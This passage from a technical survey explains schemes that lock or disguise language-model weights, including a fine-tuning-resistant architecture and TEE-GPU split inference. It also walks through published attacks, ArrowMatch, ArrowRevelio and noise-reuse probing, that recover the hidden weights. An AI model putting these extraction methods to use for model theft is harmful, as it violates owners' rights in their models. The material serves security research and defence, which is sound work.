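(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

The attacker multiplies the two published matrices together, which removes A, and then splits the product into two well-balanced matrices using singular value decomposition, a standard method. The researchers conclude that the known symmetries are too simple to resist an attacker who understands them. The attack doesn't directly break keyed locks, because the published file of a keyed lock contains only one half of the matching change, so multiplying the layers together doesn't cancel it.

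The researchers also tried to train a small MNIST network to be hard to fine-tune, by rewarding it for this. None of the runs came close to matching the rescaled weights' resistance to fine-tuning without also changing the network's outputs. This is a general problem for the defender, who has to use training to find weights that resist training.

DLR-Lock changes the architecture instead. It takes each feed-forward layer of a transformer and replaces it with a long chain of thin layers that has about the same number of weights. Each thin layer makes a small change to the list of values h that it receives:

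new h = h + α × U × SiLU(V × RMSNorm(h))

V shrinks the list, SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) acts on the short version, U expands it again, and α is a learned number. In the smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, the list has 1,024 values, V shrinks it to 32, and each chain has 141 layers. The owner first trains each chain to imitate the layer it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

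Training takes extra memory because the computer needs each layer's values again to work out the gradients. When it only runs the model, it can discard those values as soon as it has computed the next layer. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the values from the chains alone take up about 70 GB, even if the attacker leaves the chains' weights unchanged and trains only other parts of the model.

#### The cost to ordinary users

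The locked models are usable but not as good as the originals. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and the version with 8 billion weights fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. The researchers attribute the larger drop partly to a training budget that didn't grow with the model and partly to not having Qwen3's original training text. When they locked models they had pretrained themselves, accuracy changed by at most 2.9 percentage points across the tests. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU, so locking couldn't lower their scores much on that test.

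The locked models are also slower, even with software written specially for the chains, though shorter chains reduce the delay. The 8-billion-weight model took 1.21 times as long as the original to process a single prompt of 32,768 tokens, but 3.46 times as long for one of 1,024 tokens.

#### The cost of fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text with and without the lock. To reach its best result, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens and 109 times as much GPU time as the original model needed to reach the same result. The original model then went on to a better result.

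The researchers acknowledge that this factor overstates the protection, because it comes from software that runs the chains inefficiently. A training step took 24.1 times as long for the locked model in this software, but only 5.26 times as long after a standard tool optimised both models. Multiplying 5.26 by 4.8 gives a factor of about 25.

Gradient checkpointing, a common technique, makes memory less of an obstacle. The computer stores only some of the values and recalculates the others when it needs them. With checkpointing, the locked model used 31.8 GB, less than the original's 37.6 GB, but needed about a third more arithmetic.

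The protection also varies with the task. To classify sentences as positive or negative, locked models needed about as many training steps as unlocked ones, although each step took longer. On computer code, locked models eventually did about as well as the originals. On a set of harmful answers, which is closer to the misuse an owner might fear, fine-tuning took 17 to 39 times as long in the unoptimised software.

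Long chains don't seem to be the reason the locked models learn less well. A version with a single layer in place of each chain reached about the same loss as one with 142. The researchers attribute the weaker learning to the unfamiliar architecture. Another possible reason is that the replacement layers learned from far less text than the originals did.

#### Reversing the lock

An attacker can run the owner's procedure backwards and train ordinary feed-forward layers to imitate the chains. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. In the group with the best results, the run that used the least computing took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than locking the model and about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run. Attackers without the owner's text did somewhat worse with the same amount of computing.

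Repairing the model this way isn't worthwhile for someone who wants to adapt it once, but only one person has to do it and share the result. At the speed the researchers measured, a fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps on the unlocked model takes about 18 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, so 50 times as much work would take about 15 hours. Running the locked model to get its answers, which their count leaves out, would add about 9 hours with their fast software. One person could remove most of the lock from this small model in about a day on one processor.

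## Can permuted and rescaled weights stay secret while an untrusted chip uses them?

A thief who repairs a locked model by training it needs labelled data and computing time. The thief can skip most of that work if the model began as a public checkpoint and the lock only reorders and rescales the columns of each weight matrix. Several schemes for running language models on customers' devices use this kind of lock, because they leave most of the arithmetic to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) whose memory the thief can read.

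### Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU

Many trusted execution environments (TEEs) are too small or too slow to run a whole model. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used a development board whose TEE had 14 MB for applications, while the image classifier AlexNet is 242 MB. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) reports that running whole models inside Intel's SGX took up to 36.1 times as long as running them unprotected on a GPU. TZ-LLM avoids most of this delay, but only on chips whose secure side can use the fast processor.

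Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 66% of a transformer's operations to multiplication by weights, about 25% to the products that compare tokens with one another, and less than 8% to normalisation, ReLU and similar steps. A split design therefore keeps these small steps in the TEE and sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU with disguised weights. After each multiplication, the TEE corrects the result, applies the small steps and sends the GPU its next input. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls recent such designs "lock-and-key" schemes, because the owner locks the weights in advance with a secret transformation.

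The TEE also has to hide the data it sends, because an attacker who saw enough inputs together with their correct outputs could solve for the weights with linear algebra. Many designs prevent this with a one-time pad, a block of random numbers M that the TEE adds to the input X. The GPU returns (X + M)W, and the TEE subtracts MW, which it calculated beforehand. As *TEESlice* (2024) explains, this works only for linear steps, which is one reason to keep steps such as ReLU in the TEE. In ShadowNet, the pads for a small image classifier took up 37 MB, and loading new ones for each picture took about 200 milliseconds.

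### The disguise and the correction

In the product XW, each row of X belongs to one token, and each column of W holds the weights that produce one output. The owner chooses a secret matrix T that has an inverse, and gives the GPU the product WT instead of W. The GPU computes X(WT), and the TEE applies the inverse:

X(WT)T⁻¹ = XW

Suppose the columns of W are (1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9). The owner multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3, then swaps them, so the GPU holds the columns (1.5, 2.7) and (0.5, 0.05). For the input (2, 1), the calculation goes as follows.

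| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 2×1 + 1×0.1 = 2.1 | 2×0.5 + 1×0.9 = 1.9 |
| Result from the GPU | 2×1.5 + 1×2.7 = 5.7 | 2×0.5 + 1×0.05 = 1.05 |
| After the TEE's correction | 1.05 / 0.5 = 2.1 | 5.7 / 3 = 1.9 |

The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication. For 512 tokens and a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, the size used in the language model BERT-Base, the GPU performs 512 × 768 × 768, or about 302 million, multiplications. The TEE needs only 512 × 768, or about 393,000, divisions to undo the scaling, and it undoes the reordering by copying numbers to new places.

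If T were an arbitrary matrix, applying its inverse would take another 302 million multiplications, and the TEE could have computed XW itself without the GPU. Designers therefore choose reordering and scaling, which change each column separately.

Operation counts understate the split's running time because they leave out the time spent moving data. Zhou and colleagues timed one transformer block of BERT-Base in a prototype that combined reordering and scaling with added masks. The block took 856 milliseconds, including 5 for the GPU's multiplications, 321 for transfers between the GPU and the TEE, and 467 for the corrections. The prototype ran in Python, so a commercial system should be faster, but *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) also lists communication among the main practical problems of such designs.

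ShadowNet had the same difficulty on its development board. It increased prediction time by 61% for AlexNet and by 221% for ResNet-44, which has to switch between the two sides 44 times per picture. Three of the four test networks ran 9% to 13% faster with the board's GPU than with its ordinary processor, but ResNet-44 ran 12% slower.

Splitting can still save a lot of time on a computer with a better GPU. Wang and colleagues ran GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on a machine with Intel's SGX. Each input took 23.3 seconds with the whole model inside the TEE, 4.3 seconds with the model split and its weights undisguised, and 6.0 seconds with the model split and its weights disguised by ShadowNet's method.

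### The published disguises

SOTER uses the simplest disguise. It multiplies all the weights in a matrix by one secret number, then, inside the TEE, divides the result by the same number. It disguises a random selection of the model's operations this way and runs the rest inside the TEE.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reorders a transformer's matrices without scaling them. It shuffles the rows of the first matrices in each block, so the block gives the right answer only if its input has the same order. It also shuffles the columns of the attention step's last matrix, so that the step's output keeps that order. Each block has its own order, and the TEE reorders the values between blocks.

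CoreGuard uses one shuffled order for the whole model. Each layer passes its output on in that order, so the TEE has to authorise only the first input (*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*).

*A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (2024) presents KV-Shield, which reorders weights to protect the user rather than to keep the weights secret. A language model stores intermediate values for earlier tokens, and another program that copied them might reconstruct the conversation. Reordering the weights also reorders these values.

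*GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mixes columns together, which requires far more computation in the TEE. The table compares these schemes and Tempo, a design for training networks in the cloud. It follows Wang and colleagues' summary, where l is the number of tokens and n is the width of the matrix.

| Scheme | Disguise | Operations to correct one result |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | one secret factor per matrix | about l × n |
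| ShadowNet | scaling and reordering, with some random mask kernels | about l × n |
| TransLinkGuard | reordering, different in each block | about l × n |
| Tempo | scaling and reordering | about l × n |
| KV-Shield | reordering | about l × n |
| CoreGuard | reordering, the same in all layers | about l × n |
| GroupCover | mixing within k groups of columns, then reordering | about l × n² / k |

The designers had reasons to think the low-overhead schemes were secure. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who copies the disguised weights into a new model and trains it on less than 1% of the original data. This attacker did barely better than one with no access to the private weights.

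A disguised layer could have come from any of a set of original layers, and Sun and colleagues give a proof that an attacker who sees everything outside the TEE can't tell which one is real. But their conclusion can hold only if the attacker had no reason to prefer one candidate beforehand. A public checkpoint gives the attacker a very good reason, since the real layer is almost certainly the candidate that most resembles the checkpoint.

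### Matching columns by angle

Wang and colleagues turned this resemblance into an attack called ArrowMatch. They treat each column as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling changes only the length and reordering changes only the position, so neither turns the arrow. The cosine of the angle between two columns measures how similar their directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

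It is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles.

Suppose the model in the earlier example started from a public checkpoint with the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Fine-tuning turned them slightly, to (1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9). The attacker compares the disguised columns with the public ones.

| Disguised column | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0.6, 0.8) | Original position |
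|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2.7) | 0.49 | 0.99 | second |
| (0.5, 0.05) | 0.995 | 0.68 | first |

This reveals the order. To estimate the lengths, the attacker assumes that fine-tuning hardly changed them. Both public columns have length 1, so the attacker shrinks (1.5, 2.7) to (0.49, 0.87) and stretches (0.5, 0.05) to (0.995, 0.0995). The results are 3% and 0.5% shorter than the private columns but have exactly the same directions. A short training run on a few labelled examples then adjusts the lengths.

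The attacker also recovers any changes fine-tuning made to the directions of the weight vectors, because those directions come from the disguised file. The public checkpoint supplies only the vectors' order and approximate lengths. A negative scale factor wouldn't help the owner much, because it reverses the vector and gives a cosine near −1, which is just as easy to spot.

Matching is easier in a real model than in this example. A column of BERT-Base's attention matrices has 768 numbers, and two unrelated columns of that size are almost always close to perpendicular. Wang and colleagues measured the angles in three models they fine-tuned on four datasets. The table shows their average cosine distances converted into cosines and angles.

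| Private column compared with | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The public column it came from | 0.9994 | about 2° |
| The next most similar public column | 0.20 | about 78° |
| A random public column | 0.005 | about 90° |

The paper explains the small angles by arguing that a fine-tuned model has to keep the original's general abilities. It also cites research showing that fine-tuning can work with low-rank changes, which are combinations of a few simple patterns. A low-rank change can still be large, so the measured angles are stronger evidence than this argument.

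The large number of possible column orders gives almost no protection. The columns of a 768-column matrix can be ordered in about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ ways, but the attacker needs to compute only 768 × 768 = 589,824 cosines, which takes about as much arithmetic as running 768 tokens through the matrix once. Changing the key regularly, as SOTER does, doesn't prevent the attack either, because the columns have the same directions under every key. If a scheme shuffles rows, as TransLinkGuard does, the attacker compares rows instead.

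### How well ArrowMatch works

Wang and colleagues attacked three text models (BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL) and one image model (ViT-Base). They fine-tuned the models on four text datasets and three image datasets, for twelve combinations of model and dataset. They disguised each model with SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and TSQP, a scheme for networks with low-precision weights. They left out KV-Shield and CoreGuard because they use the same disguise as TransLinkGuard. The attacker had less than 1% as many labelled examples as the owner.

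ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the columns back in their original positions. After training, the lengths were on average within 2% of the private ones. The next table shows the accuracy of the attacker's surrogate model in some of the tests against TransLinkGuard. The black-box column is for an attacker who sees none of the private weights.

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Training from the disguised weights | ArrowMatch | No protection |
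|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.08% | 5.37% | 89.89% | 92.76% |
| ViT-Base, Food-101 | 36.25% | 2.38% | 85.56% | 91.49% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56.48% | 32.74% | 83.58% | 83.91% |
| GPT2-Base, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 46.66% | 52.65% | 85.36% | 86.69% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 66.97% | 50.92% | 94.95% | 94.95% |

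Across all the tests, the surrogate was on average 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who could read the undisguised weights. ArrowMatch beat TransLinkGuard in eleven of the twelve combinations by Zhou and colleagues' standard of coming within five percentage points. The exception was Food-101, a set of pictures of 101 dishes, where the gap was 5.93 points.

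Li and colleagues had tested the disguise by training directly from the disguised weights, which gave only 0.62 to 0.68 times the accuracy of the black-box baseline, depending on the scheme. This made the disguise look strong, but like the earlier repair tests, it showed only that locked weights are a poor starting point for training.

The factor of 1.67 probably overstates how much a thief would gain, because the black-box baseline is weak. SST-2 has two classes and about 67,000 examples, so an attacker with 1% of them has about 670. With those, the black-box attacker scored only 55.28% with BERT-Base and 48.85% with GPT2-Base, about as good as guessing. On CIFAR-100, the same baseline reached 44.08% with ViT-Base, while Zhou and colleagues' version, which fine-tunes the public checkpoint on 1% of the data, reached 68.44%. A better baseline would lower the factor for every attack, but the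 main result would stand: attacks on the disguised models reached nearly the same accuracy as attacks on undisguised ones.

SOTER also kept 20% of the weights inside the TEE, and TSQP trained the private model to be less like the public one. Neither extra protection helped much on average, with factors of 1.68 and 1.64. TSQP helped most clearly with GPT2-Base on MNLI, where the surrogate reached 73.29%, compared with 81.15% without protection. Pushing the weights further from the public ones would also have made the private model less accurate.

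ArrowMatch also worked when the owner fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. Against TransLinkGuard, the surrogate matched the unprotected accuracy of 90.37% with BERT-Base and came within a point of it with GPT2-Base. With ViT-Base it reached 85.26%, below the unprotected 92.65%.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the result on newer models, using an attack with the same matching step. Their ten tests of TransLinkGuard included two Qwen2.5 language models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The surrogates averaged 90.59%, compared with 91.11% without protection and 62.51% for the black-box baseline. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues also found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and used it to steal models.

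Wang, Zhou and their colleagues tested only classification, and used no models with much more than 1.5 billion weights. The matching step should work at least as well on larger models, because their longer columns are even less likely to resemble one another by chance. How well a surrogate would write long answers is less certain, because small errors could build up from token to token.

### Mixing the columns

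A disguise can change the directions of the private columns by combining them. Suppose the GPU receives the sum and the difference of the two private columns, (1.5, 1.0) and (0.5, −0.8). The closest match between these and the public columns has a cosine of only 0.94, and even that match is misleading because the sum contains both private columns. The TEE can still recover the correct outputs by halving the sum and the difference of the GPU's two results.

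GroupCover does this with larger groups. If it divides 768 columns into eight groups of 96, each disguised column combines up to 96 private ones. The TEE then needs about 96 multiplications for each output, compared with one for scaling. This is an eighth of the work of the full multiplication, which is a lot for a slow processor. More groups would reduce the work of correction but mix fewer columns in each group.

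Zhang and colleagues report that GroupCover adds 19% to the running time of an unprotected model and keeps attackers close to the black-box baseline. They had already found that the randomness in earlier disguises was so weak that an attacker could recover about 97% of a model. Wang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on GroupCover, say that GroupCover puts too much work on the TEE, but they didn't test ArrowMatch against it. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same problem across the field, with schemes being either fast or secure but not both.

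Zhou and colleagues propose a way to mix columns that takes less computation. Each disguised column combines only two private ones, and they choose combinations that are equally simple to undo. The TEE makes two passes of reordering and scaling and adds the results, which still takes about l × n operations. Their full scheme also mixes the rows this way and adds masks. Their attack on the full scheme did no better on average than the black-box baseline.

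They ran that attack without adapting it to the new disguise, and they don't claim general security. For each disguised column, an attacker who knew about the mixing could search for the pair of public columns that combines into the closest fit, instead of looking for a single match. A 768-column matrix has 294,528 such pairs. This search might be enough to undo column mixing if it were used alone, but the mixed rows and masks would make this harder.

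Wang and colleagues' own defence, ArrowCloak, instead adds a secret mask that changes the columns' directions, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents an attack that breaks it.

### Models with no public checkpoint

ArrowMatch needs public weights that resemble the private ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reordering and scaling may be good enough for a model trained from scratch, but they don't test this.

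The schemes would probably differ more in that case. SOTER's disguise would still be weak, because it hides only one number per matrix. A model like BERT-Base has twelve blocks with six weight matrices each, so the attacker would have to find at most 72 numbers, and a little labelled data should be enough to train them. CoreGuard hides a single order, so an attacker who finds it can unlock every layer, while TransLinkGuard hides a different order for each block. An attacker with a licensed device could try to learn these orders by matching its outputs, but similar attacks on LLA's shuffled neurons recovered only part of the order.

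The owner also has to make sure that no closely related model ever becomes public. If the owner later released the base model from which it made the product, or someone leaked it, a thief who had kept the disguised file could match its columns to those of the base model. Changing the key would protect only copies that the thief didn't already have.

An attacker might not need a very close public relative of the disguised model. Ordinary fine-tuning turned the columns by about 2°. If much longer training turned them by 30°, each column's cosine similarity with its public counterpart would still be 0.87, far above the 0.20 that Wang and colleagues measured for the next most similar column. The attacker also wouldn't need to know in advance which public model the disguised one came from, because comparing the disguised file with each public model of the same size would show this.

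## Does adding a secret mask to the weights protect them better?

Reordering and rescaling leave each column of a weight matrix pointing along its original line, so an attacker with the public checkpoint can recognise the column. A mask is a set of secret numbers added to the weights, which turns the columns away from those lines. But the TEE has to remove the mask's effect from every result, so the TEE's limited computing power restricts how complicated the mask can be.

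### Why not add a random number to every weight?

Suppose the owner adds an independent random number to each weight. If R is the grid of these numbers, the GPU holds W + R instead of W, and the TEE subtracts XR from the GPU's result:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

With the same private columns, (1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9), and mask columns (3, −1) and (−1, 4), the GPU holds the sums (4, −0.9) and (−0.5, 4.9). For the input (2, 1), it returns 7.1 and 3.9. The TEE multiplies the same input by the mask to get 5 and 2, then subtracts these from the GPU's results to get the correct results, 2.1 and 1.9.

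If the random numbers are much larger than the weights, the disguised matrix reveals very little, even to someone with the public checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues call this mask secure but self-defeating. R has as many entries as W, so the TEE needs as many multiplications to compute XR as it would to compute XW, and using the GPU saves it no work.

The TEE can't do this work in advance, as it does for the one-time pads that hide its inputs, because XR depends on the input.

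### Cheaper masks

Practical masks therefore need a structure that makes XR cheap to compute. Zhou and colleagues find two such structures in the published schemes.

A sparse mask, like NNSplitter's, changes only a few weights. To remove the mask, the TEE needs one multiplication per token for each changed weight, so if the owner changes 1% of the 589,824 weights in a 768 by 768 matrix, removal takes 1% of the work of the full multiplication. But the other 99% of the weights stay readable, and the direction of each column barely changes. Each column has about eight changed weights, and even if each moved by three times the typical size of a weight, the cosine between the old and new columns would still be about 0.96.

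A low-rank mask changes every weight but builds all the changes from a few secret vectors. With a single vector v, every column of the mask is a multiple of v. Suppose v is (1, 2) and the multiples are 3 and −1. The GPU then holds the masked columns (4, 6.1) and (−0.5, −1.1), and returns 14.1 and −2.1 for the input (2, 1). The TEE multiplies the input by v once, which gives 4. It then subtracts 3×4 = 12 from the first result and −1×4 = −4 from the second, which again leaves 2.1 and 1.9.

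For m tokens, an n by n matrix and r secret vectors, the TEE needs m × n × r multiplications to apply the vectors and as many again to spread the results over the columns. The full product takes m × n × n, so the share is

2 × m × n × r / (m × n × n) = 2r / n

For one vector and 768 columns, this is 1/384, or about 0.26%.

The correction is slow despite the low count. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, the GPU took about 0.25 milliseconds to multiply 768 tokens by a 768 by 768 matrix. The TEE then took 3.05 milliseconds to remove a low-rank mask with one secret vector and 9.51 milliseconds to remove one with four. It took 7.43 milliseconds to remove a sparse mask.

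Xiong, Sun and colleagues presented LoRO at NeurIPS 2025. It uses a low-rank mask but doesn't scale or reorder the weights. They report that a model protected this way takes 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one on average, compared with 112 times as long for a model that runs entirely in the TEE.

### One secret vector for every column

ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues' defence against their own attack, combines a low-rank mask with the older disguises. The owner makes the secret vector v by adding up random multiples of the private columns. Each private column w then becomes

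disguised column = p × w + q × v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. Finally, the owner shuffles the columns. To correct a result, the TEE restores the order, subtracts q times the product of the input and v, and divides by p.

The mask worked as intended. It reduced the average cosine between a disguised column and its public counterpart from more than 0.998 to about 0.10. Over the same twelve combinations of model and dataset as before, the attack that matches columns by angle averaged 60.00% accuracy, only 1.10 times the black-box baseline. The same attack averaged 87.18% against the best of the earlier schemes.

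The cost was moderate. The next table gives the time per input on a computer with Intel's SGX.

| Protection | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 ms | 1,779 ms | 23,290 ms |
| Split model with ArrowCloak | 324 ms | 725 ms | 6,394 ms |
| Split model with TSQP | 230 ms | 493 ms | 4,382 ms |
| Split model, weights undisguised | 227 ms | 485 ms | 4,341 ms |

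ArrowCloak took 42% to 50% longer to run than an undisguised split model. Correcting the results took about 41% of the running time, and the GPU's computation took 16%.

TSQP is much faster because it adds no mask. It protects models whose weights are low-precision whole numbers. These models multiply their results by a scale factor to turn them back into ordinary values, and TSQP keeps the factor secret by doing this multiplication inside the TEE. TSQP also makes the weights less similar to the public ones, which adds work during training but not when the model runs.

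### The learning-with-errors argument

Wang and colleagues also argue that recovering the weights from ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on. The task in LWE is to find a secret from many published equations, each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. Multiplying 5 by a public number, 7, gives 35, which leaves 12. Adding an error of 1 gives 13, so the published pair is (7, 13). A single unknown is easy to find by trying all 23 values, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve suitable versions with hundreds of unknowns.

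The argument starts from an equation that is always true:

public weights = disguised weights × secret matrix + (public weights − private weights)

The secret matrix undoes ArrowCloak's disguise, and the changes from fine-tuning act as the errors. Wang and colleagues convert everything to whole numbers and check that these changes are large enough and roughly follow a bell curve.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* finds several flaws in this argument. The most basic is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Writing ArrowCloak's equation in the form of LWE shows that a general method for solving LWE might break ArrowCloak. To show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, Wang and colleagues would have to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem. An easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. For example, the shortest route through four towns is easy to find by hand, even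 though it is a case of the travelling-salesman problem, which is hard in general.

The conversion to whole numbers also fails. It multiplies every number by the same scale and rounds, so a product of two numbers is scaled twice. With a scale of 100, 0.5 × 0.4 becomes 50 × 40 = 2,000, but the correct result, 0.2, becomes 20. LWE also requires public numbers that are uniformly random and independent of the errors, but here the public numbers and the errors both depend on the private weights.

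Fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce errors with the right distribution either. In the paper's tests, the weight changes followed a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model and 39 of 48 in a GPT-2 model, but in only 1 of 48 in a vision transformer and in none of the 128 layers of either image generator.

These flaws remove the reason for thinking ArrowCloak secure, but don't by themselves provide a way to break it. The same paper supplies one.

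### Finding the shared vector

The attack, ArrowRevelio, relies on every column containing a multiple of the same v. The attacker subtracts the average column from each column, then uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction in which the columns vary most.

That direction is almost certain to be v's. Suppose each column's mask is only as long as its private part. If the private parts point in all directions, their squared length is spread over 768 dimensions, while the masks' squared length is all in one. The shared direction then has hundreds of times as much squared length as any other. A weaker mask would be harder to detect, but it would turn the columns less and leave more for the older attack to match. ArrowCloak's masks are very strong because v is a sum of hundreds of columns. In tests on three models, the SVD estimate was always within 0.032 degrees of the true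 direction.

The attacker then removes the part of each column that lies along v from both the disguised and the public weights. For example, if v points along the third coordinate, this means deleting the third number. Suppose the private columns are (1, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and the owner adds 5 to the third number of the first column and subtracts 3 from the third number of the second. The public columns are (1, 0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.8, 0.3).

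| Disguised column | Compared with | Cosine with the mask | Cosine after deleting the third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 5.2) | first public column | 0.46 | 0.995 |
| (1, 0.1, 5.2) | second public column | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| (0.5, 0.9, −2.6) | first public column | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| (0.5, 0.9, −2.6) | second public column | 0.08 | 0.99 |

Deleting one number in three discards a lot, but removing one direction from a real column of 768 numbers discards on average only 1/768, or 0.13%, of its squared length. However large the mask is along v, it doesn't change the other 767 dimensions, which are more than enough to identify the column.

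ArrowRevelio matches all the columns at once so that no public column is matched twice. For each match, it estimates p and the size of the mask, then subtracts the mask and divides by p. The rebuilt column's component along v comes from the public checkpoint, and the rest comes from the private model. On BERT-Base, the whole attack took about 11.5 seconds.

The attacker needs one copy of the disguised weights and the exact public checkpoint, but no labelled data or queries. In six tests, the attack put 99.92% to 100% of the columns back in place. The table shows the rebuilt models' classification accuracy in the three tests that measured it.

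| Model and task | Private model | Rebuilt model | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A fourth model, which outlines polyps in medical images, gave the same output for 98.35% of the area. The other two were image generators, and their rebuilt versions produced recognisably similar pictures with different details.

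The BERT result is also the best practical test of the LWE argument. Every layer of the model met the conditions Wang and colleagues had set for the errors, and ArrowRevelio still recovered every column's position. The attack also recovered 99.91% of the positions in a vision transformer whose fine-tuning changes had been replaced with artificial bell-curve noise.

The attack needs the right public checkpoint, though. When the attacker used a GPT-2 checkpoint that someone else had trained separately, only 0.09% of the columns matched correctly, and accuracy fell to 51.83% on a two-class task. Choosing the right checkpoint isn't difficult, since a score based on how clearly each column matches was 0.80 for the right one and 0.01 for the other.

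### Using more secret vectors

An owner could use r secret vectors instead of one. The attacker would then have to remove r directions from each column, which leaves less of the column to match and loses more of the fine-tuning. The researchers tested this on BERT-Base with SST-2 and compared the TEE's workload with what it would be if all of the model's protected multiplications ran inside the TEE.

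| Secret vectors | Columns put back in place | Same answer as the private model | TEE's correction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the rebuilt model agrees with the private one about as often as a coin flip would, but the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. The percentages are based on operation counts, not measured times.

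The middle rows may also overstate the protection, because the attacker in these tests never trains the rebuilt model. That model has all its columns in place and lacks only part of the fine-tuning. Training it on a few hundred labelled examples might recover much of that part.

### Noise that repeats

The noise that hides a model's inputs can have the same weakness. A one-time pad keeps data secret only if it is used once, and each new pad M needs its own product MW.

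*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measures how much memory and time this takes for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights, protected by a scheme like TransLinkGuard. One matrix in each layer takes up 224 MB in the form needed for the calculation, and the TEE takes more than 70 milliseconds to multiply by it. With fresh pads, generating the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds.

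Designers can avoid this delay by calculating a few noise vectors and their products in advance, then mixing them in random proportions to make a pad for each input. With ten vectors, the table for one layer takes up about 0.7 MB, the calculation takes 0.23 milliseconds, and the first token appears after 3.61 seconds. But every pad is then a combination of the same ten vectors.

A small example with one noise vector shows how this reveals a secret order. Suppose the TEE adds noise to two values and then either keeps or swaps their order, and the noise in the output is always a multiple of (1, 2). The attacker first submits (0, 0) and gets back only noise, say (3, 6). The second number is twice the first, so doubling the first number and subtracting the second always cancels the noise. The attacker then submits (1, 0). If the TEE keeps the order, the output is (1, 0) plus noise, and the calculation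 gives 2. If it swaps the values, the output is (0, 1) plus noise, and the calculation gives −1.

With ten noise vectors, the attacker needs slightly more than ten blank inputs to learn how to cancel the noise, then one more input for each value in the layer. Attacking one layer of the Llama-3 model took 14,346 inputs and about 6.2 minutes. Attacking all 32 layers one after another would take a little over three hours. For a Llama model with 405 billion weights, one layer took about 101 minutes. The researchers also tried mixing a random selection of the noise vectors each time and storing more of them, but both changes only slowed the attack down.

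This attack doesn't need a public checkpoint or labelled data, so it also threatens models trained from scratch, which reordering might otherwise protect well enough. It recovers the weights exactly. The rebuilt Llama-3 model solved 82.34% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens a second instead of 18.

The attacker has to feed chosen values into the TEE's masking step in the middle of the model, so watching the GPU is not enough. The researchers also ran their tests on their own simulation of the protocol. They argue that a scheme like TransLinkGuard would have to reuse noise to be fast enough for a large model, so a system that used fresh noise would be safe from this attack but slow.

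SOTER and TSQP openly use the same shortcut to detect a GPU that returns false results. The TEE builds test inputs with known answers from ten stored vectors and mixes them with the real inputs. An attacker who collects enough inputs can tell the two apart, answer the tests correctly and tamper with the real results.

### Four operations behind seven schemes

ArrowCloak combines several disguises, so an owner might hope that combining more of them would be safer. Zhou and colleagues show that there is little to gain. They describe seven schemes with four operations: adding a sparse mask S, adding a low-rank mask L, scaling the columns (D) and reordering them (Π). Any combination of these, in any order and with any reasonable number of repeats, comes down to

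disguised weights = (W + S + L) D Π

This works because each operation keeps the others' structure. For example, scaling the columns of a sparse mask gives another sparse mask, and adding two low-rank masks gives a mask whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. A second round therefore mostly changes the secret numbers and keeps the same kind of disguise. An attack on the full formula applies to every scheme in the family.

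The Collapse attack compares several copies of the same weight matrix that the TEE disguised with different keys. Many schemes produce such copies because they change their keys regularly, so that an attacker can't learn much about any one key.

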